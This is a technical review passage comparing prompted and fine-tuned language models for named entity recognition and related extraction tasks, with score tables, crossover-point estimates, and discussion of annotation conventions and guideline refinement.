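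The gains from adding demonstrations to a prompt shrink quickly. On MedMentions, Mistral's F1 was 0.399 with one demonstration, 0.469 with three, 0.496 with five and 0.509 with ten. Only Mistral and GPT-4o improved fairly steadily. Gemma 3 peaked at 0.374 with three demonstrations and fell to 0.329 with ten, as more of its outputs broke the required format.

Ye and Mitchell left those invalid outputs out of the F1 calculation, which inflates the weaker models' scores. With ten demonstrations on MedMentions, 47.9% of Gemma's outputs were invalid. Counting them as empty answers would lower its F1 from 0.33 to about 0.20, assuming the excluded abstracts contained a typical number of entities. The same correction would lower Mistral's F1 by less than 0.01.

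### A crossover near 66 abstracts

To simulate scarce labels, Ye and Mitchell cut the MedMentions training set to 20, 40 and 100 abstracts. They fine-tuned the biomedical encoders on each subset and gave Mistral ten demonstrations from the same subset.

| Labelled abstracts | Mistral, 10 demonstrations | PubMedBERT | BioLinkBERT | BioBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.433 | 0.370 | 0.356 | 0.332 |
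| 40 | 0.449 | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.365 |
| 100 | 0.454 | 0.502 | 0.490 | 0.464 |

Five times as many labels added 0.13 to PubMedBERT's score and 0.02 to Mistral's. The lead changed hands between 40 and 100 abstracts. Drawing a straight line between those points for each system puts PubMedBERT's crossover at

$$n^* \approx 40 + 60 \times \frac{0.449 - 0.411}{(0.449 - 0.411) + (0.502 - 0.454)} = 40 + 60 \times \frac{0.038}{0.086} \approx 66.$$

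The same calculation gives 74 abstracts for BioLinkBERT and 94 for BioBERT. Learning curves usually bend, so a line on a logarithmic scale may be more realistic. That line gives 60 abstracts for PubMedBERT, which agrees with the figure of about 60 that Ye and Mitchell mention.

The estimate is rough because these systems were scored on only the first 40 test abstracts, to save computation, and the paper reports no spread across training subsets. The gap between the two curves changes by about 0.0014 per training abstract, so a chance error of 0.03 in the gap would move the crossover by 21 abstracts, to about 45 or 87. If invalid outputs lowered Mistral's score by 0.01, the crossover would come 7 abstracts earlier without them.

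The encoders were adequately trained. Ye and Mitchell ran 200 passes over 20 abstracts, 100 over 40 and 50 over 100, or roughly 300 to 400 weight updates for each training set size.

Annotating 66 abstracts is also more work than the number suggests. The 879 test abstracts in MedMentions contain 39,201 labelled mentions, or about 45 each. At that density, 66 abstracts contain about 3,000 mentions, an average of roughly 140 per entity type. A hundred sentences from a dataset with one entity type, as Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues used, take far less work to annotate. Crossover points reported in different units, such as abstracts and sentences, need to be converted to a common unit before they can be compared.

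The figure also comes from only one way of prompting. Each Mistral prompt contained ten demonstrations whether the team had 20 labelled abstracts or 100, so it left out most of the labels. Phi-4, with an input limit of 16,384 tokens, could take five MedMentions demonstrations but not ten, which suggests that Mistral, with a limit of 128,000, could take a few dozen. Using them might improve Mistral's scores and increase the number of labels fine-tuning needs to overtake it.

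Wrong labels also delay the point at which fine-tuning overtakes prompting. Ye and Mitchell had the language models annotate all 2,635 training abstracts, then removed wrong labels at random to reach a chosen error rate. BioLinkBERT's F1 fell from 0.632 with clean labels to between 0.455 and 0.521 when half the labels were wrong. Mistral, with ten equally noisy demonstrations, scored 0.433 to 0.487. When 60% of the labels were wrong, Mistral led by 0.471 to 0.418 on labels from Gemma and by 0.420 to 0.412 on labels from Phi-4. Gemma and Phi-4 mostly made errors of omission, and an encoder trained on thousands of these errors learns to make them too. The prompted scores again come from 40 test abstracts, and from a single run.

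### Five hundred demonstrations outside medicine

Zhang and colleagues extended the prompted curve to as many as 500 demonstrations, on news, social media posts, and restaurant and film queries. For each dataset they drew random training sentences and reused the same set in every prompt, so the number of demonstrations equals the label budget. Their baseline was BERT-base, fine-tuned on the full training set. The table shows results for GPT-4o, and the last row gives the best earlier result they list for each dataset.

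| | CoNLL-2003 (news) | WNUT 2017 (social media) | MIT-Restaurant | MIT-Movie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 67.5 | 47.9 | 58.1 | 59.3 |
| 5 | 76.3 | 52.3 | 66.7 | 63.8 |
| 50 | 87.1 | 54.1 | 70.7 | 65.6 |
| 100 | 87.4 | 54.8 | 72.3 | 65.9 |
| 300 | 87.7 | 56.3 | 77.5 | 67.5 |
| 500 | 88.8 | 57.5 | 79.4 | 72.1 |
| BERT-base, full training set | 87.9 | 50.3 | 78.8 | 61.2 |
| Training sentences for BERT | 14,041 | 1,000 | 7,660 | 7,816 |
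| Best earlier system | 94.3 | 52.8 | 79.6 | 71.2 |

GPT-4o passed BERT's full-data score with 5 demonstrations on social media posts and films, 400 on news and 500 on restaurants. With 500 demonstrations, the four largest models with scores in the results table beat BERT in 15 of 16 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 74.8 on restaurants. The small models, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, beat BERT only on films. On social media posts they scored 35.6 and 33.2, against BERT's 50.3.

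On news, the prompted model's performance is nearly flat after 50 demonstrations. On restaurants and films, it is still rising at 500, and it gains more between 200 and 500 than between 50 and 200. A prompted model that seems to have levelled off may therefore still improve with more examples.

Retrieving demonstrations helped more when the prompt contained few of them. On news, GPT-4o scored 85.8 with ten retrieved demonstrations and 80.6 with ten random ones. With 500, the scores were 91.1 and 88.8. Only the random scores show how prompting performs with few labels, because retrieval chooses from a larger labelled set.

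These results support the full-data claim against BERT-base, where prompting used 500 labels and BERT used up to 14,041. They don't show how many labels BERT needs to overtake prompting, because Zhang and colleagues tested it only with full training sets. Where prompting with 500 demonstrations beat BERT trained on the full dataset, BERT would need more labels than the dataset contains. A stronger fine-tuned model can overtake prompting with the labels available. On news, the best earlier system scored 5.5 points above GPT-4o with 500 random demonstrations, and the eight open models that Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned averaged 93.6 on the same dataset.

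Their second experiment, on machine annotation, includes a comparison with equal numbers of labels. DeepSeek-V3 with 100 demonstrations averaged 79.4 over five subjects: artificial intelligence, literature, music, politics and science. GLiNER, an encoder-based model already trained on large amounts of NER data, averaged 77.2 after fine-tuning on 100 sentences per subject. Prompting led in all five subjects, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. For these texts and this encoder, fine-tuning would need more than 100 sentences per subject to overtake prompting.

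### Why the two studies disagree

Both studies included GPT-4o, so the choice of prompted model probably doesn't explain why encoders were far ahead in one and level or behind in the other.

The encoders differ more. Ye and Mitchell used specialised encoders and changed the training settings for small subsets. Zhang and colleagues used a general encoder and trained it on every dataset with the same settings, five passes over the data at a learning rate of 0.00001. On the 1,000 social media sentences, the encoder received about 315 updates. The encoders trained on the MedMentions subsets received about as many, but at a learning rate ten times higher. Even within the biomedical study, the choice of encoder could reverse a result. On the safety reports, GPT-4o scored 0.599, above ModernBERT's 0.523 but below PubMedBERT's 0.697.

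The number of demonstrations also matters. Zhang and colleagues retrieved up to 500, while the biomedical study stopped at ten. With ten, GPT-4o in the first study trailed BERT by 2 points on news and 5.5 on restaurants but led on the other two datasets. The two studies differ less in information than these counts suggest, because ten MedMentions abstracts contain about 450 labelled mentions, whereas the first study's demonstrations are single sentences. Abstracts also fill the prompt faster, which makes it harder to test as many in the biomedical study.

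Outside medicine, the texts and schemas probably favour general models. The names of people, places, films and dishes are common on the web, and the four non-medical datasets have 4 to 12 entity types. MedMentions has 21, and some are hard to tell apart. The schemas cannot be the whole explanation, because NCBI-Disease has only one type and the best encoder still led by 15 points.

Contamination could have helped the prompted models in any of the main comparisons, since all the datasets have been public for years or draw on public documents. The concern is greatest for CoNLL-2003, because Sainz and colleagues got a commercial model to output the dataset's training labels. However, GPT-4o scored only 67.5 on CoNLL-2003 without demonstrations, so it did not simply reproduce the correct labels.

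Ye and Mitchell checked Mistral for test-data leakage by fine-tuning it on the MedMentions training set and putting labelled test abstracts in its prompts. Its F1 rose from 0.58 to 0.67. They reasoned that a model so sensitive to test data would have scored higher from the start if it had seen that data in pretraining. The check is weak because labelled test abstracts in a prompt may affect the score differently than a faint memory of them would, and nobody knows what Mistral would have scored without any exposure.

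### Thousands of demonstrations in classification

Classification examples are short, so researchers can put thousands in one prompt and compare prompting with fine-tuning at label counts where fine-tuning usually does well. In *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) made this comparison with Llama 3.1 8B on five datasets of short texts, such as questions to a bank, with 6 to 151 categories each. They filled a 90,000-token prompt with 2,400 to 3,450 random examples, then fine-tuned the same model on the same examples. They also fine-tuned it on each full training set, which had 5,000 to 20,000 examples.

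| Dataset | Categories | Examples per category | Prompted | Fine-tuned on the same examples | Fine-tuned on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | 6 | 525 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 60 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| NLU | 68 | 51 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 31 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Clinic-150 | 151 | 20 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Average | | | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

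With about 3,000 labels, prompting led by 8 points on average, and fine-tuning on the full datasets only matched it. The crossover for this model, if there is one, is therefore near the full size of these datasets or beyond it. That is far more labels than in biomedical NER, and this comparison used the same model for both methods.

The gap between the two methods grows as the number of examples per category shrinks: 0 points with 525 examples, 5 with 60, 7 with 51, 10 with 31 and 18 with 20. This suggests that fine-tuning needs a certain number of labels per category, so the total needed to overtake prompting depends on how many categories the schema has. Five datasets are too few to establish this, and they also differ in subject and difficulty.

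Fine-tuning may have been at a disadvantage. Xiao and colleagues added a new classification layer to the fine-tuned model. In Mosbach and colleagues' 16-example tests, this did worse than having the model write the answer. Xiao and colleagues restricted the prompted model to valid category names, which rules out formatting errors. They used only 250 test examples per dataset and averaged the results over ten runs. The task does not involve marking spans or giving several answers for one text, so the result does not carry over directly to NER.

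### When more examples lower the score

The prompted curves so far have mostly risen or levelled off, but adding examples can also make a model worse. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel et al., 2025) tested seven models on sorting software requirements into functional ones, which describe what a program does, and non-functional ones, such as speed or security, with up to 160 examples retrieved for each test sentence. On the larger of its two datasets, GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B did best with about 5 to 20 examples and then declined slowly. DeepSeek-V3 levelled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and Llama 3.2 3B got worse from the start.

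The best number of prompt examples depends on the model, and finding it takes labeled data. Tang and colleagues chose the number for each model by testing every candidate on held-out data from the same dataset. With the number chosen this way, Llama 3.1 8B reached a weighted F1 of 0.95 on the two-way task, against 0.94 for the best fine-tuned encoder. On a finer 12-way task, the best prompted model scored 0.92 and the best encoder 0.96.

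Prompting may start to lose accuracy at fewer examples when each example is longer. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (Hu, Lian and colleagues, 2025), which used worked solutions to mathematics problems, two Qwen models built for very long inputs lost accuracy sharply beyond 900 examples, whereas Xiao and colleagues saw no such drop with 3,000 short ones. Prompting with three examples matched a model fine-tuned on 5,000. Fine-tuning kept improving with more data while prompting got worse, so fine-tuning overtook prompting at around 5,000 examples, though on a task very different from extraction.

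Scores can also fall because of the particular examples used. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) tested five models on 200 news articles with 0 to 8 demonstrations. Llama 3.3 70B had a macro-F1 of 0.907 with no demonstrations, 0.635 with two and 0.781 with eight. GPT-4o-mini rose from 0.845 to 0.897 over the same range. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.525 with none to 0.865 with one, then fell to 0.553 with eight. But Dwivedi and Soni drew the demonstrations from one fixed pool and always sorted them by category, so they cannot separate the effect of the number of demonstrations from that of their selection and order. Their first parsing program also misread many of Llama 3.3's answers, and correcting it raised the measured score as much as threefold.

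*From Pixels to Pairs* (2026) directly measured how the choice of demonstrations affects the extraction of field names and their values from scanned forms and similar documents. With three demonstrations in each prompt, the scores of both Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B depended on which three were used. Sets of very simple examples did worse than representative ones, but scores did not rise steadily as the examples became more complex. The choice of examples also determined whether the whole target document fitted in the prompt.

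*DynaContext* (2026), which extracts parameter values from written descriptions, found that 3 or 5 retrieved examples worked best for six of eight models. Five retrieved examples added 7.5 points of F1 to a basic prompt but only 4.1 to an optimised one. According to the paper, this is because the examples and the better instructions partly teach the same things about the schema, the format and when to leave a field empty. A well-written prompt therefore scores higher before any examples are added and gains less from each label.

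Adding demonstrations to the prompt can badly hurt a fine-tuned model's performance. Ye and Mitchell fine-tuned Mistral on MedMentions with no examples in its training prompts. It scored 0.553 when tested without examples and 0.112 when they added one demonstration. A researcher who reuses a few-shot prompt for a fine-tuned model could mistake the drop in score for a failure of fine-tuning.

### Newer models and the crossover

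Better language models raise prompting scores at every label count, so fine-tuning needs more labels to overtake prompting. The longest series of scores is on NCBI-Disease, where GPT-3 had an F1 of 51.4 with 100 labels in 2022. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking large language models for biomedical natural language processing applications and recommendations*, got 59.9 from GPT-4 with at most one demonstration, and retrieving more did not help. GPT-4o reached 74.5 with ten retrieved demonstrations. In *A Guideline-Augmented Multi-Agent Framework for Schema-as-Code Biomedical Named Entity Recognition*, published in October 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored between 81.7 and 82.3 across four prompting methods. The choice of method mattered much more for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored from 62.3 to 77.7.

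The best biomedical encoder in Ye and Mitchell's tests scored 89.1 on this dataset. Chen and colleagues list a fine-tuned system at 90.9, but it was trained on large amounts of machine-labelled text as well as the human labels. Over four years, the gap between prompting and full-data fine-tuning has shrunk from nearly 40 points to between 7 and 9. The prompting scores come from studies that used different prompts and label budgets, so this trend is not a controlled comparison.

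Outside medicine, prompting already matches fine-tuning on some datasets. *IntLawNER* (2026) tests NER on international law, with entity types such as treaties, resolutions and domestic laws. With five demonstrations, Claude Opus 4.6 had a micro-F1 of 0.873 and GPT-5.5 had 0.861, compared with 0.849 for a fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa-large. The encoder's score is at the lower edge of Claude's confidence interval, so the difference may be small. The fine-tuned models did worst on rare types, which had few training labels. Newer models still benefited from demonstrations, with five raising Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.723 to 0.871. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Opus 4.6, at 0.842 with five demonstrations.

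There is little evidence on the strongest current models. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) covers medical question answering, diagnosis and images, but no extraction dataset. In a November 2026 study of Japanese case reports, Han and colleagues prompted open models without demonstrations, which gives only the zero-label point on a learning curve. An arXiv search in early December 2026 found no NER tests of GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 4 on the datasets in this section, although results may exist elsewhere.

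Going by the MedMentions figures, if a prompted model scored 0.05 higher than Mistral at each size, PubMedBERT would overtake it at just over 100 abstracts instead of 66, which is roughly 1,500 more labelled mentions. If the prompted model scored 0.64 or more with a hundred abstracts, it would at least match PubMedBERT trained on all 2,635, so PubMedBERT would not overtake it within the dataset.

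## Task features that favour prompting or fine-tuning

The crossover point varies widely between datasets, partly because of the choice of models and partly because the tasks differ. Many of the results so far fit the hypothesis that fine-tuning helps most where the correct output depends on conventions that a short instruction does not convey.

A convention in this sense is a rule that a reader could break despite understanding the text perfectly. The "Association" label in BioREDirect is an example, because annotators used it whenever they could not settle on a more specific relation. As a rough sketch, suppose that a share $c$ of the correct answers depends on such rules, and that a model without the rules still matches them a fraction $g$ of the time. Conventions then cost the model about

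$$c\,(1 - g)$$

of its accuracy. With $c = 0.4$ and $g = 0.5$, it loses 20 points however well it reads. Fine-tuning on enough labels should raise $g$, and so should writing the rules into the prompt. If the hypothesis is right, prompted models should do well where few answers depend on conventions, fall behind as the schema gets harder to guess, and recover when the prompt contains the rules.

### Named quantities in scientific papers

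Measurements leave little to interpret, so $c$ should be small. *Large language model-enabled automated data extraction for concrete materials informatics* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a chain of prompts to collect the ingredients, curing conditions, specimen sizes and strengths of concrete mixtures from the text and tables of research papers. It ran the prompts with 17 language models, without fine-tuning any of them, and compared the output with 3,015 records that people had extracted from 58 papers. A number counted as correct if it was within 5% of the reference. Every model had an overall F1 above 0.85, eight were above 0.95, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reached 0.98.

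Some of these fields depend on conventions, but each convention fits in a line of the prompt. If a paper mentions only "room temperature", the model should record 23°C. "Moist" curing means 95% humidity unless the paper gives another figure, and curing under a plastic sheet means 90%. Li and colleagues also screened more than 27,000 papers down to 278, dropping those with undefined acronyms or ambiguous tables. They drew the 58 test papers from these 278, so the scores describe performance on well-reported data.

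*Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (Romanov, Bax and Niederer, 2026) used harder texts. Seven models had to rebuild a table in a 2006 review that lists how strongly troponin C, a protein in heart muscle, binds calcium. They worked from 18 of the original articles, some from the 1980s. For each of 39 measurements, the models had to report seven facts: the species, temperature, troponin preparation, measurement method, magnesium concentration, and two constants for binding strength. Each model got the same expert-written prompt and read every article five times through its ordinary web interface. The results table gives the percentage of facts each model got right.

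| Model | Worst run | Best run | Right in at least three of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 94.1 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 80.2 | 93.4 | 93.0 |
| Opus 4.7 | 89.4 | 92.7 | 92.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.0 | 93.8 | 91.2 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 79.9 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 78.4 | 95.2 | 89.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 75.5 | 93.0 | 87.9 |

The gap between a model's best and worst runs ranged from 2.6 to 17.6 points. With only one run per model, Kimi K2.6 could have ranked first or last. Across all models, 19.2% of the facts were right in some runs and wrong in others. Li and colleagues set the temperature to 0 to make their outputs repeatable, so their scores include no estimate of this variation.

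The models reported the two binding constants correctly in 99.0% and 99.8% of cases, but the troponin preparation in only 80.7%. The scoring method exaggerates this contrast. Romanov and colleagues used the constants to match each output row to the reference table, so a matched row almost always has the right constants. In a separate tally of the constants, the three leading models averaged 97.1% and the other four 93.0%. The errors on troponin preparation are still real, and may come as much from misreading old methods sections as from missing conventions.

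The study's accuracy measure also ignores rows that the reviewers had not asked for. Opus 4.7 produced the fewest, but it still returned 1.9 extra rows for every expected one, so about two-thirds of its output was surplus. If those rows counted as false positives, its row-level F1 would be about 0.5. The extra rows contained data that came from the articles but did not answer the researchers' question. Reviewers also follow conventions about which of a paper's measurements belong in a review, and here even an expert's prompt did not fully convey them.

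Romanov and colleagues tested the models on eight of the articles and found that every model was less accurate with a prompt it had written itself from a short brief than with the expert's prompt. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 95.6% to 90.3%. Accuracy on the measurement method fell by an average of 27.5 points, the most of any field, and the researchers suggest that this was because the models' prompts lacked the expert's explicit rules for interpreting methods. But accuracy on the troponin preparation, the hardest field, fell by only 2.1 points, so the expert's prompt had added little there.

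Sometimes experts share no convention that a prompt could convey. In a second task, two reviewers with doctoral training judged whether ten papers on brain organoids (lab-grown clusters of brain cells) met 23 reporting criteria. They disagreed on 20.9% of the judgements, and on half of those about tests of cell function. The models agreed with the reviewers about as often as the reviewers agreed with each other. A model fine-tuned on one reviewer's answers would learn that reviewer's habits.

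Neither of these studies includes a fine-tuned model, but a prompted score close to the maximum leaves little room for one to do better. If a prompted pipeline has an F1 of 0.98, a fine-tuned model can beat it by at most 0.02 on the same papers.

### Large closed schemas

A closed schema is a fixed list of types from which the model must choose. As the list grows, an instruction defines the boundaries between types less clearly. Dobrovolskyi (2026), in *Security Document Classification with a Fine-Tuned Local Large Language Model*, tested a list of 51 subcategories in seven categories, such as credentials, medical data and safe documents. The task was to classify whole documents rather than find spans, so it is only an analogy for extraction. Dobrovolskyi also built the winning system, designed the categories and created the main test set.

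That system is Qwen 3.5, an open model with 27 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 78,358 samples, more than half of them written by GPT-4. The main test set has 1,000 synthetic documents, and the external one has 500 documents from public collections covering four of the seven categories. The commercial models received the same prompt that the fine-tuned model was trained with, without demonstrations. The table shows accuracy in percent.

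| Model | Seven categories | 51 subcategories | External documents, by category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B, fine-tuned | 95.0 | 48.2 | 93.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B, prompted | 86.3 | 19.0 | 86.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79.9 | 23.0 | 86.4 |
| GPT-5 | 76.9 | 11.6 | 65.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.4 | 21.0 | 82.0 |

The fine-tuned model beat the commercial models by 15 to 20 points on the seven categories, but it beat the best of them by only 7.4 points on the external documents. Comparing the two Qwen rows is more useful because they differ only in training. Fine-tuning added 8.7 points on the seven categories and 29.2 on the 51 subcategories, a pattern the convention hypothesis predicts.

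GPT-5 often answered with subcategory names that are not on the list, such as "credentials.aws_access_key_id", which is a sensible name for a leaked Amazon key but is wrong under exact matching. Dobrovolskyi says the prompt contained the category taxonomy, which may not mean all 51 names. Listing every name and forcing the model to choose from the list would have prevented this error, but not confusion between neighbouring subcategories. Even the fine-tuned model chose the wrong subcategory more than half the time.

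The prompted commercial models also flagged 22% to 63% of safe documents as sensitive, compared with 2% for the fine-tuned model. Prompted models have similar trouble with the null class in extraction.

The external test set also shows that learning conventions can hurt a model on a new source. Five of the set's six sources have counterparts in the training data, and on those 400 documents the fine-tuned model scored about 97% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 83%. Dobrovolskyi kept the sixth source, a set of medical transcriptions, out of training. All the prompted models classified every transcription correctly, but the fine-tuned model got only 82% right. It labelled the other 18 as personal information, and its explanations cited the American health privacy law. Either label is defensible for a patient's record, but the model had learned a different boundary between them from the one used in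 the test set.

A long list of types favours fine-tuning only if there are enough labelled examples of each type. Dobrovolskyi had about 1,500 training samples per subcategory. Xiao and colleagues had only 20 examples for each of 151 categories, and prompting easily outperformed fine-tuning.

### Many linked relations in one text

A text with many relations poses a different problem because the system has to output a whole network of links. *LLMs Underperform Graph-Based Parsers on Supervised Relation Extraction for Complex Graphs* (Gajo, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) compares four language models with a graph-based parser. The parser uses a frozen BERT encoder to represent each word, then scores every pair of words for a possible link in a single pass. It has 124 million weights, of which at most 14 million are trained. The language models, all fine-tuned, have 7 to 70 billion weights and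 write out the relations one after another. The table gives the best micro-F1 for each kind of system.

| Dataset | Average relations per text | Best fine-tuned language model | Graph-based parser |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL04 (news) | 1.4 | 0.717 | 0.668 |
| ADE (drug side effects) | 1.6 | 0.836 | 0.697 |
| SciERC (scientific text) | 2.4 | 0.444 | 0.351 |
| enEWT (web text, grammatical links) | 17.8 | 0.851 | 0.865 |
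| SciDTB (research abstracts) | 23.4 | 0.886 | 0.918 |
| ERFGC (recipes) | 49.2 | 0.606 | 0.713 |

The language models did better than the parser on the three datasets with few relations per text and worse on the three with many. On recipes, Gajo and colleagues report that the parser led the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 by 13.2 points. A 70-billion-parameter Llama narrowed the gap to 10.7 after longer training. Within the recipes, the best Qwen model did worse on texts with more relations (a correlation of −0.64), and this relationship was much weaker for the parser (−0.21).

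Gajo and colleagues suspect that brackets, labels and other formatting in a long written answer separate the words the model has to connect, but they did not test this. The recipes are also the longest texts and have only 242 training examples, so the number of relations may not be the only cause.

The main systems are all trained, so the comparison is about which type of model to train and is weak evidence about prompting. The only prompted baseline was Mistral 7B, which scored 0.002 on recipes with no demonstration and 0.056 with one, but a small model with at most one example does not represent current systems well. Stronger prompted models may have the same weakness, since they also have to write out their answers. Mraz and colleagues found that prompted models missed relations in crowded abstracts when they extracted all the relations together.

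In a side experiment, Gajo and colleagues replaced the instructions with a meaningless identifier and fine-tuned a 14-billion-weight Qwen model. It did as well on average as with real instructions, and slightly better on some datasets. A fine-tuned model can therefore learn the whole task, including its conventions, from the labelled examples alone.

### New hospitals and other languages

A hospital without its own labels might use a model trained by another hospital. In *Information Extraction from Clinical Notes*, Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2024) annotated 1,588 notes from four sources with medical problems, tests, drugs and other treatments, plus 16 kinds of detail such as dosage and severity. They trained BERT-type encoders and LLaMA models on notes from three sources and tested them on all four, keeping i2b2 out of training to see how well the models transfer. Some i2b2 notes come from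 Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which also supplied the MIMIC-III notes used in training, so not all of the i2b2 hospitals were new to the models. The scores are F1 under exact matching.

| Source of test notes | Training notes from that source | Entities, BERT | Entities, LLaMA-3 70B | Relations, BERT | Relations, LLaMA-3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UT Physicians | 1,292 | 0.921 | 0.932 | 0.898 | 0.937 |
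| MTSamples | 96 | 0.833 | 0.876 | 0.670 | 0.795 |
| MIMIC-III | 25 | 0.810 | 0.855 | 0.808 | 0.858 |
| i2b2 | 0 | 0.798 | 0.872 | 0.703 | 0.744 |

With 1,292 notes from the same source, LLaMA was 1 point ahead of BERT on entities. On the unseen i2b2 notes it led by 7 points, because BERT's score fell by 12 points and LLaMA's by 6. On relations, both models lost about 19 points and the gap between them stayed at 4. The 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 got most of the benefit on entities, scoring 0.852 on i2b2.

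Hu and colleagues fine-tuned every model, so these results show how well trained models transfer but not how they compare with prompting. They also annotated all four sources under one schema, so the i2b2 notes had unfamiliar wording but followed the same annotation rules. A hospital with its own rules for what counts as a problem or a treatment should expect a larger loss in performance.

Frydman-Gani, Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Large Language Models for Psychiatric Concept Detection*, compared prompting with fine-tuning on Spanish psychiatric records. Two clinicians annotated 2,000 documents from a hospital in Manizales, Colombia, for symptoms and other concepts such as guilt, delusions and poor insight. The study tested 11 open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on the 109 concepts that were common enough to score. The best macro-F1 was 0.60 without demonstrations,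 0.74 with up to five example phrases per concept, and 0.86 after fine-tuning on 1,477 documents. An older system of hand-built text patterns, which covers 88 of the concepts, scored 0.85. The study did not test BERT-type encoders.

Most prompted models reported many concepts that the documents did not contain. Aya 8B found 89% of the concepts, but only 13% of its positive answers were right. The researchers asked prompted models about each of the 109 concepts in a separate query, which may have encouraged false positives because most documents contain few of the concepts. The fine-tuned models listed all the concepts in a document at once. The few-shot prompts also needed more labels than they appear to, since Frydman-Gani and colleagues took the phrases in them from the most frequent annotations in the whole training set.

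The gains from fine-tuning support the convention hypothesis, but labels can teach a convention only if annotators follow it consistently and the training set covers its main forms. Fine-tuning raised average F1 by more than 0.7 over prompting without demonstrations on four concepts, including "hypothymia" (low mood) and "altered prospection". Most of the four had at most 15 annotated training instances, but clinicians worded them almost identically each time, so a few labels were enough to teach the link between phrase and concept. Fine-tuning helped little with broad concepts that clinicians express in many ways, such as "poor response to psychotropic medications". Fine-tuned models also did better on concepts that the two annotators agreed on more often.

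At a second Colombian hospital, the fine-tuned models lost between 0.02 and 0.16 in macro-F1, and the larger models lost least. Aya 35B fell from 0.86 to 0.83, and Qwen2.5 7B from 0.81 to 0.65. Every fine-tuned model still did better there than its untuned version had without demonstrations. The same clinical team annotated both sets of documents, so again the wording of the documents changed more than the annotation rules.

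None of this isolates the effect of language. Frydman-Gani and colleagues suggest that prompted models might do better on English records, because Spanish makes up little of their pretraining text, but they did not test any English records. Over-reporting also occurs in English. Martin, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *A Large Language Model Leaderboard for Clinical Note Entity Extraction*, ran open models on English notes from a hospital in Calgary, and the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had a recall of 0.97 and a precision of 0.4. The Japanese case reports that Han and colleagues annotated have the same confound as the Spanish records, since they combine a non-English language with a schema of 113 types.

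### Putting the conventions in the prompt

If prompted models fail because they lack the annotation rules, giving them the rules should help. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (Kim, Kim and Aizawa, 2026) tested this on three sets of biomedical abstracts. It compared a short prompt listing the entity types, a prompt with the full guidelines the human annotators followed, and a prompt with a version of those guidelines refined by a language model. The scores are F1 under strict matching on 100 abstracts per dataset.

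| Dataset | Model | Short prompt | Full guidelines | Refined guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCBI-Disease | GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| BC5CDR | GPT-5 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| BioRED | GPT-5 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
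| | DeepSeek | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

The full guidelines helped every model on every dataset, and they helped most on NCBI-Disease, where GPT-5 gained 27 points. This version of the dataset divides disease names into four types. "Diastrophic dysplasia" is a specific disease, while "autosomal recessive disease" is a disease class. A disease name that describes another noun, as in "ALPS phenotype", is a modifier. Annotators skip general words such as "syndrome" but mark "cancer" and "tumor". A doctor could not guess these rules from the names of the types. BC5CDR has only chemicals and diseases, and GPT-5 gained 5 points there. (The NCBI-Disease scores are not comparable with those from tests that treat every disease name as one type.)

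To refine the guidelines, Kim and colleagues imitated the way annotation teams train a newcomer:

1. A model annotates ten training abstracts, and software compares the result with the answer key.
2. The software groups the errors by type and picks the most frequent group.
3. The model compares those errors with cases it got right and describes the pattern behind them.
4. It turns the description into one general rule, including when the rule does not apply, and inserts the rule into the guidelines.
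5. The loop repeats until F1 reaches 0.9 or stops improving.

GPT-5's most frequent error in its first round on NCBI-Disease was missing a disease class. For example, one title describes a family with "microcephaly, mental retardation, and short stature". The answer key marks all three as disease classes, but GPT-5 marked none. With a new rule to mark each condition in such a list, missed disease classes fell from seven to one. But the rule also led GPT-5 to mark "copper accumulation", which the key leaves out, in a description of an inherited disorder.

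Refinement added 1 to 3 points in most cases and 5 for GPT-5 on BioRED. Gemini's gains were statistically significant on all three datasets, GPT-5's only on BioRED, and DeepSeek's on none. Ten abstracts can contain only some of a corpus's conventions. Ten BioRED abstracts have about 350 labelled mentions, compared with about 80 in ten from NCBI-Disease, which may be one reason GPT-5 gained more on BioRED. Kim and colleagues did not test whether the same ten abstracts would have helped as much if used as demonstrations.

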